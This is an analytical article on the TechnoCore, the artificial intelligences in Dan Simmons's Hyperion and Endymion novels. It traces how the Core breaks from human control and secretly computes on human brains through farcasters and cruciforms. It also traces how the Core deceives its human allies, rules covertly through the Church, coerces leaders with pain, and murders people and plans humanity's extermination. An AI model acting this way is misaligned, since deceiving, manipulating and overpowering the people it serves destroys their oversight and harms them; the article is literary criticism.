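# The TechnoCore in Dan Simmons's Endymion and The Rise of Endymion

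## The TechnoCore before Endymion

The TechnoCore (or "the Core") is a society of self-governing artificial intelligences in four science fiction novels by the American writer Dan Simmons. The novels form two stories of two volumes each: *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), then *Endymion* (1996) and *The Rise of Endymion* (1997). In the first pair, an interstellar human state learns that the Core, its ally for centuries, has turned on it, and breaks up its own civilisation to be rid of the Core. The second pair opens nearly three centuries later, and Simmons assumes that readers know most of this history. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Simmons, Dan* lists a Hugo and a Locus Award for *Hyperion*, a British Science Fiction Association Award and a Locus for *The Fall of Hyperion*, and another Locus for *The Rise of Endymion*. Shelf Awareness' *Obituary Note* (2026) reported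 that Simmons died on 21 February 2026 at the age of 77.

### What the Core gave and what it took

The human state, the Hegemony, covers some two hundred worlds and moons and about 150 billion people, under an elected chief executive, Meina Gladstone. It is held together by farcasters, portals that take travellers instantly from one world to another. The linked worlds are called the WorldWeb, or the Web. People commute between planets, and the rich own houses whose rooms stand on different worlds, each with its own agreeable climate. Palmer (1999), in *Galactic Empires and the Contemporary Extravaganza*, calls this a caricature of people who move between Manhattan, Aspen and Cannes.

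The Core, rather than human engineers, invented the farcaster and runs it. Humans created the Core's first artificial intelligences, which peacefully broke away from human control more than three centuries before *Hyperion* begins. The poet Martin Silenus, one of the pilgrims whose life stories make up that novel, slept through the break on a long space voyage. He mentions it only in passing, saying that the Core left human service and then "offered its help as an ally rather than a slave". Ahonen (2022), in *Tietoisuuden virtausta kvasihavainnoituvissa Gibson-matriiseissa*, a Finnish thesis on the novel's artificial intelligences, pieces together the Core's history from scattered remarks like this.

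Besides the farcasters, the Core supplies the fatline, which carries messages faster than light, and an AI Advisory Council that counsels the government on questions up to and including war. It also supplies forecasts, and Shmoop's *The TechnoCore*, a study guide to *Hyperion*, puts their accuracy at 98.9995 percent for human events up to two hundred years ahead. Much of the plot comes from the remaining one percent or so. The Core cannot predict events on the planet Hyperion, a thinly settled world outside the Web, and it resists every proposal to connect the planet. Hyperion is home to the Time Tombs, structures that travel backwards through time. The Shrike, a four-armed metal creature that can manipulate time, prowls around the Tombs and impales its victims on a steel tree.

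Simmons hints in *Hyperion* that the alliance has been bad for humanity. One pilgrim, a former planetary governor known only as the Consul, has talked with the Ousters, humans who left the Hegemony's sphere to live in deep space and reshape their bodies to suit it. He learned from them that the Core deliberately caused the black hole that swallowed Old Earth, which everyone had supposed was an accident, and planned the scattering of humanity that followed. The Consul also describes a quiet policy of exterminating any alien species that might one day compete. He took part in several of these exterminations on the Hegemony's behalf, but Ahonen interprets the policy as the Core's. The Consul says the Ousters have gone on evolving while the people of the Web live in pale copies of Old Earth's cultures.

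Readers learn only in *The Fall of Hyperion* that the Core has been using human brains as computing hardware, the harm that matters most for the later books. Whenever people pass through a farcaster, the Core uses their neurons for its own calculations without their knowledge. Palmer points out the irony that people in the Hegemony play while the Core calculates, informs and remembers for them, yet they have been working for the Core all along.

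### Three factions and a machine god

Most of what *Hyperion* reveals about the Core's politics comes from Johnny, a cybrid, whose body is grown from human genetic stock and whose mind is an artificial intelligence based in the Core. Treaties between the Core and the Hegemony allow only a handful of cybrids. The Core built Johnny's mind as a reconstruction of the English poet John Keats, using letters, diaries, the testimony of friends and, above all, the poems. Johnny hires a private detective, Brawne Lamia, to find out who murdered him. The killer had cut the link between Johnny's body and his mind in the Core, and Johnny had lost part of his memory. He and Lamia become lovers, break into the Core's data with a hacker's help, and learn the outline of its internal divisions.

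| Faction | What it wants done with humanity |
|---|---|
| Stables | Keep it; some form of symbiosis should continue |
| Volatiles | Destroy it as a threat |
| Ultimates | Whatever best serves the Ultimate Intelligence project |

The Ultimate Intelligence is the godlike machine mind that the Core is trying to build. Johnny says the Ultimates have been obsessed with it for five centuries, which would make the project older than the Core's secession. He says "the existence or extinction of the human race is of interest to them" only as it bears on the project. The Stables and the Volatiles disagree about whether humanity should survive, and the Ultimates can decide the matter. They will side with whichever faction's position would get the Ultimate Intelligence built sooner.

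Critics have softened or simplified this scheme. *The Hyperion Cantos by Dan Simmons* (Webb, 2019) describes the Ultimates as prepared to make way for a negotiated new order, which is milder than Johnny's wording. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction counts only two factions, one for order and one for chaos, although the novel has three.

Johnny also tells Lamia that the rival groups' scenarios both include an interstellar war and that there is no escaping it. He says the outcome on Hyperion is uncertain but the Web is certain to be disrupted, and the Ultimates use this as their main argument for hurrying the Core's next evolutionary step. Shortly afterwards, the Core's agents kill Johnny. Before he dies, he copies his mind into an implant in Lamia's skull, and she discovers that she is pregnant by him.

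### Ummon's account

*The Fall of Hyperion* adds an account of the Core from one of its own members, Ummon, an old and powerful intelligence who shares a name with a Chinese Zen master and talks in riddles and parables. Ummon speaks once with Lamia and the copy of Johnny she carries, and once with Joseph Severn, a second Keats cybrid who narrates much of the novel and dreams what is happening to the pilgrims as it happens. Both conversations take place in the megasphere, the information space where the Core's intelligences live. Palmer points out that in chapter 33 this space has grown into something organic, a second nature, and no longer resembles the city of lights familiar from cyberpunk fiction.

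In the first conversation Ummon tells a story about the far future. The Core's project succeeds, and the resulting Ultimate Intelligence sends word back through time that it is not alone. A second Ultimate Intelligence has grown out of humanity by something like a cosmic accident. Webb lists its three parts as Intellect, Empathy and the Void Which Binds, which she glosses as quantum reality. The two gods are at war, but Empathy did not want to fight, so it fled back in time and hid in human form. The human god will not go on without it.

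The Shrike is part of this war. It hunts for Empathy, the missing part, and the steel tree of impaled people is bait, meant to broadcast enough suffering to draw Empathy out of hiding. The Time Tombs carry the Shrike back from the future. Webb adds that the Stables built the Keats cybrids as another trap, with bodies so suited to Empathy that it might settle in one, but both cybrids declined to be gods and sided with people. Ummon gives inconsistent accounts of who sent the Shrike. According to Krekeler's plot summary, Ummon describes it in the first conversation as an extension of the machine god, but says in the second that both gods helped send it.

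Ummon also tells Lamia that elements of the Core murdered her father, a senator, because he insisted on bringing Hyperion into the Web before the Core could account for it. Ummon admits to ordering the attack on Johnny. Ummon's own party, Lamia learns, had given Gladstone a choice between the certain extermination of humanity and a war over Hyperion that would bring slaughter but leave the outcome open. Gladstone chose war. Ummon then destroys and absorbs the copy of Johnny in front of Lamia and throws her out.

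The second conversation explains why any of the Core's intelligences would want an open outcome. Once born, the machine god will feed on the data and energy of the existing intelligences until nothing of them is left. The Ultimates accept this, but Ummon does not, which in the terms of *Hyperion* places it nearest to the Stables. Severn also learns where the Core physically is, which human intelligence services had never settled. It lives inside the farcaster network, in the gaps between portals, and does part of its thinking with the brains of the people passing through. Ummon also tells Severn that he is Empathy's chosen vessel, but Severn concludes that he is not.

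That is the story as readers had it in 1990, and the later novels correct parts of it.

### Why Gladstone destroyed the farcasters

Gladstone's war begins at Hyperion, where she commits about two thirds of the Hegemony's forces against an approaching Ouster fleet. Other fleets, apparently also Ouster, then attack the almost undefended worlds of the Web and burn two of them. The Core's spokesman, Councilor Albedo, proposes wiping out the Ousters with a giant version of the deathwand, a Core weapon that kills people and leaves everything else intact. Humanity could shelter in the labyrinths, vast and ancient tunnel systems under several planets, while the weapon is used.

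Several things persuade her that the offer is the real attack. The Consul, whom she has sent to negotiate with the Ousters, learns that they have attacked only Hyperion. An admiral sends film of the autopsy on a supposed Ouster from one of the invading ships, and the corpse consumes itself as dead cybrids do. Father Paul Duré, a Jesuit who wandered into a labyrinth through the Time Tombs, has seen it filled with hundreds of thousands of human corpses. Severn, whom the Core diverted from the palace, is dying of tuberculosis in a copy of Keats's rooms in Rome. He tells her in a dream what Ummon told him.

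The Core is the invader. It no longer needs a human civilisation, only human neurons, and it plans to keep a stock of survivors in the labyrinths, kept alive by a parasite that revives the dead. The farcasters are both its home and the place where it harvests human thought. Destroying them would therefore hit the Core everywhere at once, but the Hegemony cannot survive without them.

Gladstone's plan depends on the Core's location, and the characters know their evidence for it is thin. Admiral Singh tells Gladstone she is mad and draws a pistol, and General Morpurgo kills him. When she worries about relying on a dream, Morpurgo replies that dreams are sometimes all that separates people from the machines. She addresses every world and gives the order. In Krekeler's summary, the fleet destroys 263 singularity containment spheres, the engines of the network, and with them more than 73 million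 portals. Morpurgo times his own ship to be in transit when the spheres are destroyed and sets off the deathwand between the portals, where the Core is supposed to be.

This event is called the Fall. Travellers who are partway through farcaster doorways die or lose limbs, and millions die in homes that only a farcaster could reach. People who had gone to work that morning are now years from their children by the fastest ship, eleven years in one case. Hundreds of thousands lose their minds when the flow of data stops. Gladstone walks out to a mob on the capital world and lets it kill her.

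The blow against the Core seems complete. The invading ships turn out to be empty, and the invasion stops. Severn, now a disembodied mind, watches the Web's information network collapse. The fatline goes dead. Webb, writing only about the first two novels, says that the TechnoCore is destroyed along with the farcasters. Most readers in 1990 would have agreed. But this conclusion assumes that the Core had nowhere else to live, and the only evidence for that was Ummon's word.

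### The cruciform

The parasite in the labyrinth plan first appears in the opening tale of *Hyperion*, which has no obvious connection to artificial intelligence. Duré, a priest and archaeologist, has faked evidence that Christianity reached a colony world before humans did, hoping to revive a Church that has shrunk to a few million members. His superiors find out and exile him to Hyperion. In a remote region he finds the Bikura, a small people who seem to worship a cross.

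The cross is a living organism called the cruciform, which attaches to the chest and spreads under the skin. When the host dies, it rebuilds and revives the body and mind. But it works from the last version it had, so each resurrection produces a copy of a copy. The Bikura are the survivors of a party of settlers who arrived centuries earlier and have been dying and reviving ever since. By now they are bald, sexless and dull-witted, and they kill strangers who do not carry the cross.

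Duré receives a cruciform and cannot remove it. Cutting at it or moving away from the region causes unbearable pain. To stop the cycle of death and revival, he nails himself to a tesla tree, a native plant that stores electric charge and discharges it as lightning. He repeatedly burns to death and revives there for seven years, until a younger priest, Lenar Hoyt, finds him. The parasite drops off at Hoyt's touch, and Duré can finally die.

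Hoyt leaves with two cruciforms, his own and Duré's. When the Shrike kills him in *The Fall of Hyperion*, Duré is resurrected in his place, with his mind intact. The Shrike later removes Duré's own cruciform but leaves Hoyt's, so Hoyt should come back when Duré next dies. By the end of the novel Duré is Pope, and at a farewell dinner some of the surviving pilgrims wonder whether Hoyt would become Pope when Duré dies. The question is still open when the novel ends. Neither novel suggests a way to avoid the decay that ruined the Bikura.

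### Two hundred and seventy-four years later

*Endymion* begins 274 years after the Fall, according to the synopsis in Penguin Random House's *Endymion by Dan Simmons*. The Church, once a remnant, now rules most human worlds through its civil and military government, the Pax. People know the events of the first two novels mainly from the *Cantos*, an epic poem by Martin Silenus, who is still alive. The poem is a useful device for Simmons because its account can be wrong.

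The narrator is Raul Endymion, a former soldier whom a court on Hyperion has condemned to death after an unfair trial. Silenus has him rescued and gives him a list of nearly impossible tasks, the first of which is to protect a girl named Aenea. Her mother is Brawne Lamia, a human, and her father is Johnny, the first Keats cybrid, whose body the Core made. Before her birth, Severn's surviving mind had called her the One Who Teaches. She went into the Sphinx, a Time Tomb that leads one way into the future, and is about to come out. Raul writes in hindsight, and he already calls her "our messiah" in the opening lines, which Worlds Without End excerpts.

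The Pax is waiting for her too. It has sent Father Captain Federico de Soya, a priest who commands a warship, to take her into custody. The Kirkus review reprinted by the Iowa City Public Library mentions the extraordinary speed of the ship the Pax gives him. Raul gets to her first. With an android called A. Bettik, they escape down the river Tethys, which once ran from world to world through farcaster portals. The portals have supposedly been dead since the Fall, but they work for the three travelers.

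## How the Core rules through the Church

The Pax teaches that Aenea is a dangerous abomination. The Core, which survived the Fall and has been the Church's secret partner for more than two centuries, wants her caught because it fears she will break its hold on humanity.

The A.V. Club's *Dan Simmons* calls the partnership between the Church and the Core a "secret pact". In Christianity Today's *Blest Be the Void That Binds* (1997), Susan Wise Bauer writes that a corrupt Church has "purchased" the technology of resurrection from the Core. "Purchased" is a little misleading, because the Church continues to depend on the Core for as long as it wants its people to come back from the dead.

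### What each side supplies

The Core gives the Church working cruciforms, a new starship drive, and the services of a few agents who look human. The cruciform, the parasite that ruined the Bikura, now resurrects a dead person in about three days with mind and memory intact. In exchange, the Core gets billions of people who ask for the parasite and a navy to hunt Aenea. Kirkus Reviews (1995) summed up the human side of the deal by saying that the Pax rules through its possession of cruciforms.

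Ordinary believers know nothing of the Core's part in this. Chapters 2 and 3 of *Endymion* (Simmons, 2014, the German edition of the 1996 novel) show how the cruciform affects an ordinary person. Raul, then a hunting guide on Hyperion, struggles with a client who is trying to shoot him, and the gun goes off and destroys the man's head. The client is a born-again Christian, which in these novels means someone who carries a cruciform, so he revives and testifies at Raul's trial, where he and his friends lie. The court cannot make well-connected born-again Christians take a truth drug, and it turns down Raul's offer to take one himself. The judge sentences Raul to death in less than twenty minutes.

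That night a young priest, Father Tse, tells Raul that if he accepts Christ before the execution, he will wake three days after it. Raul says he knows how the cruciform works. Tse corrects him, saying that it is the grace of the Lord that works, not the cruciform. Raul replies that he does not need a symbiont to make him even more of a slave, and Tse is furious.

Tse is plainly sincere, which probably helps the Core more than anything its own agents could do, since a frightened prisoner might well listen to a kind priest but would hardly listen to a machine. Raul, who does not suspect the Core's involvement, still refuses because he objects to owing the Church a lifetime of service.

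### A drive for people who can die

The Core provides the Gideon drive, which takes a ship almost instantly between any two points in human space but kills everyone aboard. The crew's cruciforms then rebuild them with the help of resurrection crèches on the ship, normally over three days. People without cruciforms can use the drive only to send unmanned probes. The Pax calls its Gideon ships archangels.

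The alternative is the Hawking drive, a human invention. It is faster than light but still slow, and its passengers incur a time-debt because more time passes at home than on the ship. Random House's excerpt from chapter 1 of *The Rise of Endymion* shows how much this matters to a government. When Pope Julius XIV dies, a dozen archangels carry the news at once to the sixty or so most important systems. Another eighty-five ships with Hawking drives prepare to take the result of the next election to some 130 lesser systems, on voyages of days to months with time-debts of weeks to years. Most of the cardinals who live on other worlds vote by encrypted recording because they would rather not die making the trip, even with resurrection guaranteed.

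The drive therefore makes the Church more dependent on the Core than resurrection alone would. If the Church lost the cruciform, it would also lose the use of its fastest ships. The Ousters, whom the Pax is fighting, do not carry cruciforms, so they could not crew a captured ship or match its speed even if they learned how the engine works.

### How Hoyt became pope, nine times

As Pope, Duré took the name Teilhard I, after Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who believed that consciousness was evolving towards union with God. Duré's reign was short. He died nine years after the Fall, and Lenar Hoyt came back to life in the body they share. The cardinals then elected Hoyt as Pope Julius.

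A painting in the waiting room of Cardinal Lourdusamy, the Vatican's Secretary of State, shows the Church's official version of what followed. An archangel hands Hoyt the first cruciform while Satan, in the form of the Shrike, looks on helplessly. People high in the Church instead credit Lourdusamy, then a minor diplomat, with guiding Hoyt to the secret that tamed the parasite. The narrator will not vouch for this, and neither version mentions the Core. Since the Core supplies the cruciforms, it is reasonable to infer that a Core envoy played the part the painting gives to the archangel.

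Julius has a weak heart and refuses to have it repaired, saying that a pope should live out his natural span and the Church should then elect a new one. The cardinals have re-elected him eight times. *The Rise of Endymion* opens with his ninth death.

Later in the chapter, *Endymionův vzestup* (Simmons, 2021), the novel's Czech edition, describes Duré waking on the third day in the Pope's private resurrection chapel. Lourdusamy comes in with a large chalice, two Swiss Guards and a tall man in grey. Duré works out the date and tells the cardinal that it is 270 years since Lourdusamy poisoned him. He recognises the man in grey as Albedo, once the Core's spokesman to Gladstone and now its envoy to the Vatican. Duré asks whether Albedo has come to give his tame Judas courage.

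The guards hold Duré while Lourdusamy cuts his throat, catches the blood in the chalice and pours it over the corpse. Albedo then touches the two guards on the back of the neck, and they burn from the inside until only fine dust is left. Lourdusamy says it is a pity about the shroud, which has to be woven again after every resurrection because the stains never come out.

That remark makes the killing sound routine, but there were fewer murders than papal deaths. At the start of chapter 2, Raul says that Julius had died for the ninth time and Duré had been murdered for the fifth. Duré says that he last woke fifty-seven years earlier. The novel shows him killed on this return and implies several other murders, but it does not make clear what happened at the remaining papal deaths. The scene also gives him two cruciforms without explaining why, although the Shrike removed one of them in *The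 Fall of Hyperion*.

The timetable fits the murder well, though Simmons does not spell out the connection. An ordinary resurrection takes three days, but the narrator puts the Pope's about six days after his death. If Duré wakes on the third day and his murder restarts the process, Hoyt should be back on the sixth.

Hoyt, Lourdusamy and Albedo know about the bargain, but almost no one else who serves it does. The fate of the two guards shows how the secret has been kept.

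In a 1997 BookPage interview, *World-class maker of worlds*, Simmons said that he did not believe in prophecy and that his Catholic Church was "not meant to be a prediction". He said the story was about "what happens whenever religion and power go hand in hand". He was not against the Church, but he thought that control over other people almost always corrupts those who have it, and that this has been especially tragic for religions. Lourdusamy fits the description. He has held office for over two hundred years, and on the morning after the Pope's death he knows that he may be the most powerful human in the galaxy.

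In Simmons's novels, the Church takes the Core's technology, tells believers that it comes from God, and kills people to keep the source hidden. This is hard to reconcile with Saunders's reading in *AIPolitics 17.5*. After Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on artificial intelligence in May 2026, Saunders credited Simmons with foreseeing that the Catholic Church would be the institution to judge what such technology means for human dignity.

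### How the reader finds out

*Endymion* reveals the secret slowly. The travellers reach Hebron, a Jewish world, and find it abandoned. Later they reach Qom-Riyadh, an Islamic world, and its people are gone too. Neither world is Christian, so a reader might reasonably suspect the Pax of removing populations that would not convert.

Meanwhile, Lourdusamy has added a new member to de Soya's crew, Rhadamanth Nemes, supposedly from a new corps of officers. When their ship, the *Raphael*, jumps to the frozen world of Sol Draconi Septem, the drive kills de Soya and his soldiers as usual. Nemes, who is not human, survives and has about three days to herself while the others revive. She flies down to the planet and kills the people who had befriended Aenea, among them an exiled priest. Then she links herself to the farcaster there and learns where Aenea has gone and where she will go next. Since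 the farcasters belong to the Core, the reader can by now connect Cardinal Lourdusamy to the Core, although none of the human characters can.

On God's Grove, a forest world that invaders burned during the war of the Fall, twelve-year-old Aenea tells Raul and A. Bettik that an unknown power, not the Core, moved Old Earth. She also suggests that the Core emptied Hebron and Qom-Riyadh and is behind both the Church's revival and the hunt for her. She is guessing at this point, but she turns out to be right.

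The Core shows no such caution in the second book. In the first chapter, a day after the Pope's death, three figures who look like siblings, the males Gyges and Briareus and the female Scylla, leave the *Raphael* and land on God's Grove only minutes after a jump that should have killed them. They use the ship's energy beam to melt the rock in which de Soya had trapped Nemes, and pull her out. She learns that she has been there for four years, and that the Core knew all along where she was and also knew she had failed. One of the three calls the four years a reminder. They need her now because Aenea is coming back. The scene with Albedo and Lourdusamy comes soon afterwards.

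Raul was present at neither scene, but he insists in chapter 2 that he has not guessed or invented them, and that later events let him know details such as what Albedo was wearing. The change in narration seems deliberate. In Locus' *Dan Simmons* (1997), Simmons admits that he is sometimes irritated when a writer turns out to have used unreliable narrators, and that he has used them himself. He hoped readers would see the last book as "finally getting a clear perspective" on the other three.

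### De Soya stops obeying

De Soya starts out as a loyal and stubborn hunter. On the planet Renaissance Vector, Aenea persuades him to let her ship land, then escapes in it through a farcaster. He searches for her through one system after another, dying painfully and reviving at every jump, which he probably could not keep up without believing in the errand.

De Soya begins to have doubts when Nemes, who wants the ship to go to God's Grove, plants a message in its communicator giving the new destination. He cannot stay alive through the jump to watch what happens, so he secretly orders the ship to revive the crew in six hours instead of the usual three days, although the faster revival is riskier. Nemes takes the dropship down to lay an ambush, confident that nobody will wake in time. The Shrike appears and blocks her attack on Aenea. De Soya, alive again in orbit, fires the ship's weapon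 at Nemes and lets Aenea escape.

The Core's secrecy helped cause this. Because nobody could tell de Soya what Nemes was, she had to forge a destination and work while the crew lay dead. Had he known, he would have had less reason to check.

De Soya returns to Pacem, the Church's capital world, to find out the truth about her. The Fleet strips him of his command and sends him to the desert planet MadredeDios as a parish priest. When *The Rise of Endymion* begins, he has spent four years there, in a mining town with fewer than three hundred permanent residents. Four of them come to his early Mass. He prays for forgiveness for the violence he committed as a captain, and he has rediscovered his vocation. Then Admiral Marget Wu appears at the back of the church and gives him ten minutes to pack. He silently repeats Christ's prayer in Gethsemane, that this cup might pass from him. When he opens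 his eyes, the chalice is still on the altar and the admiral is still waiting. Simmons follows this scene almost immediately with Lourdusamy's chalice of blood.

Hoyt, re-elected as Urban XVI, announces a Crusade against the Ousters, and the Pax wants de Soya to fight in it. De Soya mutinies when he finds that the Crusade involves killing Ouster children, and he later renounces the cruciform. Nemes had already shown him that his superiors were hiding something, but he disobeys because of the children. The Core needs officers who obey the Church out of faith, and some of them take that faith seriously enough to disobey. Better secrecy could not fix this weakness, because de Soya would have had reason enough to mutiny even if the Core had never existed.

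### What would happen if one side walked out

Kenzo Isozaki heads the Pax Mercantilus, the league of Catholic trading companies, and the narrator ranks him second in power only to Cardinal Lourdusamy. He is loyal mainly to his own interests. His spies have heard a rumour that the Vatican is ready to replace Julius with Lourdusamy. While the Pope's body lies in state, Isozaki and three colleagues visit the cardinal to promise their support.

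Lourdusamy answers with a lecture on how conclaves work, which all four already know. He says the last nine elections were by acclamation, through the direct intervention of the Holy Spirit, and he has no reason to expect this one to differ. His visitors understand that he does not need them. They have also taken a serious risk. A century earlier, Julius excommunicated Isozaki's predecessor for a minor misjudgement and took away the man's cruciform. The man spent the rest of his life cut off from all Catholics, who make up the whole population of Pacem, and was not resurrected when he died.

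The Core could withhold resurrection from the Church, just as the Church can withhold it from a merchant. Simmons never sets out the terms of the alliance, so the effects of a cutoff have to be inferred from what each side controls. Without resurrection, no crew could survive a jump in an archangel. The Pax would still have its Hawking ships, but messages and fleets would take months to reach places they now reach at once. Its leaders would also begin to die permanently, perhaps starting with the pope, whose heart has already failed nine times. The Core can also kill individuals when it needs to. In the novel, Albedo murders Cardinal Mustafa (the Grand Inquisitor), and Nemes's siblings murder Admiral Wu. Both victims had been serving the Pax.

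The Church's main weapon against the Core would be to tell its people that the Core is alive and where the cruciform comes from. Doing so would also expose the Church, which has told billions of believers that the cruciform is a gift from Christ and has banned Silenus's *Cantos*. Lourdusamy in particular would have to explain what happened to Pope Teilhard.

The Core works through the Church even though it could use force. Four creatures like Nemes could terrify any planet, and on Hebron and Qom-Riyadh the Core evidently managed without anyone's consent. It probably prefers the Church partly because of history. When people last learned that the Core was their enemy, they wrecked their own civilisation to destroy it, and they are unlikely to attack something they believe is already dead. Persuasion also takes less effort than force. The Core wants cruciforms on billions of chests, and Father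 Tse's fellow priests put them on people who are grateful to receive them. The drawback is that the Core must work through people who have their own beliefs and ambitions, and it cannot explain itself to most of them.

By the end, the people at the top are also acting for themselves. Lourdusamy defies the Core and has Aenea burned to death, which sets off revolts against both the Pax and the Core. Isozaki has schemed throughout the novel, and the Vatican has tried to keep him busy with the nominal command of a crusade. He now seizes Pacem, drives out the Core's forces and sets up a provisional democracy. The punishment that ruined his predecessor has lost much of its force because many people have already given up the cruciform.

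## What the cruciform does for the Church and for the Core

Believers accept the cruciform because it brings them back from the dead. According to Christianity Today, it records the host's personality and genetic makeup. Resurrection would require both, the genetic makeup to rebuild the body and the personality to restore the mind. The Core has other uses for the parasite, which Raul learns about only late in *The Rise of Endymion*.

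### From death to waking

Herrig, the businessman client who dies in the struggle with Raul, is a good test of the process because so little of his head is left. In *Endymion*, Pax forensic specialists pick fragments of his skull and brain out of the floor and wall with needle-fine tweezers, then bag the body and fly it to the city of Port Romance. Six days later Herrig testifies in court, pale and shaky after a three-day resurrection.

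A machine called a resurrection crèche regenerates a cruciform carrier from the remains, but the mind can hardly come from them. The deathwand in Raul's execution cell burns out every synapse that holds memory or personality, yet convicts with cruciforms have come back from it. Most won't discuss the experience, but other prisoners have heard that it feels as if every nerve in the brain were exploding. If the convicts' memories survive, the cruciform parasite must hold a copy of them, and if they remember the pain, that copy must run up to the last moment of life. Prison gossip is weak evidence, but Duré also wakes knowing that Lourdusamy once poisoned him, which supports the same conclusion.

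Resurrection restores people without improving them. Pope Julius evidently comes back each time with the same weak heart. Lourdusamy has looked like a man in his late fifties for more than two centuries. Both cases make sense if the cruciform returns its host to a stored pattern that includes the body's flaws.

Resurrection requires some remains. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of storytelling devices, carriers in the later novels die permanently if they are vaporised, melted or devoured. In *Hyperion* it took fire and a nuclear warhead to keep the Bikura dead. This is presumably why Albedo reduces the two Swiss Guards to dust after Duré's murder, since ordinary corpses could be resurrected and talk about it.

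The cruciform is also limited in how quickly it can safely revive someone. De Soya orders his ship to revive the crew in six hours instead of the usual three days. TV Tropes describes the risk as "major Body Horror", meaning a body that comes back badly wrong. De Soya gives the order in secret, so he takes that risk for his soldiers as well as for himself.

### What the Core improved

The Pax's cruciform causes none of the decay that ruined the Bikura, or none that anyone notices. Hoyt still governs after dying nine times, and archangel crews routinely die in the course of their work.

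The other change is that Christians in the Pax can carry their cruciforms across the galaxy without pain. The original parasite tortured Duré whenever he tried to leave its home region, and Random House's excerpt describes Hoyt as "anguished and pain-ridden" before he found the secret that tamed it.

The improvement came from the Core. According to an answer to *what role did the tunnels cruciform parasites play in hyperion*, a question on a Stack Exchange site for science fiction readers, the Core made both the parasite and the labyrinths to keep enough people alive and compliant for their brains to go on computing. If so, the old version may have been good enough for its first purpose, since a dull, sexless population shut up in tunnels would still have had neurons for the Core to use. But nobody would have volunteered to join that population, and the Core's later plan depends on volunteers.

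### A network people wear

Kirkus Reviews called the cruciforms "symbiotes" in its review of *Endymion* and parasites in its 1997 review of the sequel. Biologists use "symbiosis" broadly for organisms living closely together, but in everyday use it implies that both benefit, while a parasite only takes from its host. The cruciform helps its hosts and also takes from them, but they know only about the help.

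Raul hears the rest at the Biosphere, a shell of living trees that the Ousters have grown around a star. The cruciforms give the Core access to their hosts' brains, which it links into one enormous parallel computer. It did the same with the brains of farcaster travellers before the Fall. TV Tropes treats the two as successive versions of one technique, which seems right, but the second is much better for the Core.

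The Core could use a person's brain through a farcaster only while that person was passing through it, but a cruciform stays on its carrier's chest for life and through every resurrection. Pacem alone has one and a half billion people, all of them carriers. The cruciforms are also harder to attack. Gladstone could order a fleet to destroy the farcasters' engines, but no commander could order the same against the cruciforms, because the attack would kill the people it was meant to save.

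This largely explains how the Core is still thinking nearly three centuries after it lost the farcaster network, but not how it survived the first few years. The Church began handing out tamed cruciforms only after Hoyt replaced Duré, nine years after the Fall. Until then there were hardly any carriers, so the Core must have relied on something else during those years. Some of its old equipment did survive Gladstone's attack. The portal that Aenea uses on Renaissance Vector is almost undamaged after a minute of sustained fire from one of de Soya's ships.

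Using a brain as a processor is also different from living in it, and Ummon distinguished the two when he explained the farcasters. Once the Core's thinking has moved to the cruciforms, we can reasonably infer that much of the Core runs on their human hosts, but not that all of its intelligences live there.

According to TV Tropes, the Core also computes on the brains of billions of people it keeps in cold sleep. These people may include the missing populations of Hebron and Qom-Riyadh, who had not accepted the cross.

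The Ousters are outside this system because they carry no cruciforms. According to Kirkus Reviews, the Church wages its holy war against them in return for the parasites, and the Core considers these peaceful people a threat. Soon after Raul learns what the cruciform is for, the Pax attacks the Biosphere, and a few dozen archangels kill millions of Ousters.

### Pain and killing

The Core removed the automatic pain that confined Duré to one place, but it can still use the cruciform to hurt the host on command. TV Tropes compares the cruciform to a shock collar and says that Albedo uses it in *The Rise of Endymion* to punish several of his human partners when they overstep. The powerful people of the Pax wear the same device as everyone else, so the Core can coerce them without relying on their ambition or faith.

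Simmons foreshadows this when Father Tse visits Raul in prison. Raul has an implant on his temple that guards can trigger remotely to give him a crippling headache. He taps it as he makes his remark about symbionts and slavery, and neither man knows that the comparison is almost literally true.

One reader commenting on *what role did the tunnels cruciform parasites play in hyperion* found the parasite too literal an allegory of the control the Church used to have in Ireland. The allegory fits the Pax, which can grant or refuse resurrection. It fits the Core less well, because the Core doesn't care what its hosts believe as long as they keep wearing the cruciform.

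The worst thing Raul learns is that the Core murders people whenever it needs more processing power. The benefit isn't obvious, since a dead brain does no thinking. One possible explanation is that living hosts are using their own brains, whereas hosts whom the cruciform is rebuilding don't need theirs yet. The labyrinth full of corpses that Duré saw would fit this guess. Whatever the mechanism, the Core causes some of the deaths from which the cruciform rescues believers.

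### What each resurrection costs

Resurrection also does harm that no host would ever feel. It draws its energy from the Void Which Binds, and the damage is permanent.

In *The Fall of Hyperion*, the Void was one of the three parts of humanity's future god. In the later novels it is a place, or something like one. In a passage quoted by Christianity Today, Raul describes a realm "stitched of quantum stuff" that lies under and around ordinary space and time. It obeys physical laws, but thought and feeling structure it, and he calls it "an artifact of the universe's consciousness of itself". Thinking beings' memories persist there after their deaths. Raul thinks people have always half sensed this realm, and that the feeling gave rise to myths, ghosts and messiahs.

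The Core found the Void long before it dealt with the Church. The same review quotes another sentence from the novel, which describes the farcaster as an interface to the Void that the Core could use only by leaving traces behind. The fatline also worked through the Void. So the inventions that held the Hegemony together, and the one that holds the Pax together, all exploit the same medium. Publishers Weekly, reviewing the novel in 1997, said that faster-than-light travel turns out to have "a dark side that could destroy the universe".

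The novels would have an objection to the cruciform even if the Core were harmless, because each revival benefits one person but damages something that everyone shares, including the dead, whose memories are part of it. People on Pacem haven't heard of this damage, so they couldn't weigh it against the benefit.

### Aenea's communion

Aenea offers another way into the Void. Her followers drink wine mixed with a little of her blood, which carries a virus that changes their bodies so that they can learn to reach the Void themselves and can no longer carry a cruciform. By the time Raul finds her again, on the Buddhist world T'ien Shan, she is twenty-one and has already given communion to many people on the planets she has visited.

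Drinkers mainly gain contact with other people. They can experience the memories of the living and the dead as if they were their own. With practice they may also learn to "freecast", or travel between worlds through the Void without a portal. The contact can also be unpleasant. TV Tropes describes Raul living through the lives and deaths of strangers, unable to stop the visions. He learns to tune them out, but they stay at the edge of his awareness.

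Drinkers give up resurrection. Bauer writes in Christianity Today that their consolation is the return of their feelings, experiences and intelligence to the universe, "as water flows back into water". According to TV Tropes, Aenea holds that death is the end of existence. The two accounts are compatible if the Void preserves what people thought and felt but not the people themselves. That would be much less than the Church offers.

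The ritual deliberately copies the Catholic Mass. In the novel, Jesus had discovered the Void and tried to share it with his disciples by putting blood in the wine and scrapings of skin in the bread. He could also move through the Void, and appeared to the disciples in their future while he was still on the cross. They didn't understand, fell back on dogma, and lost the way into the Void, which Aenea is reopening.

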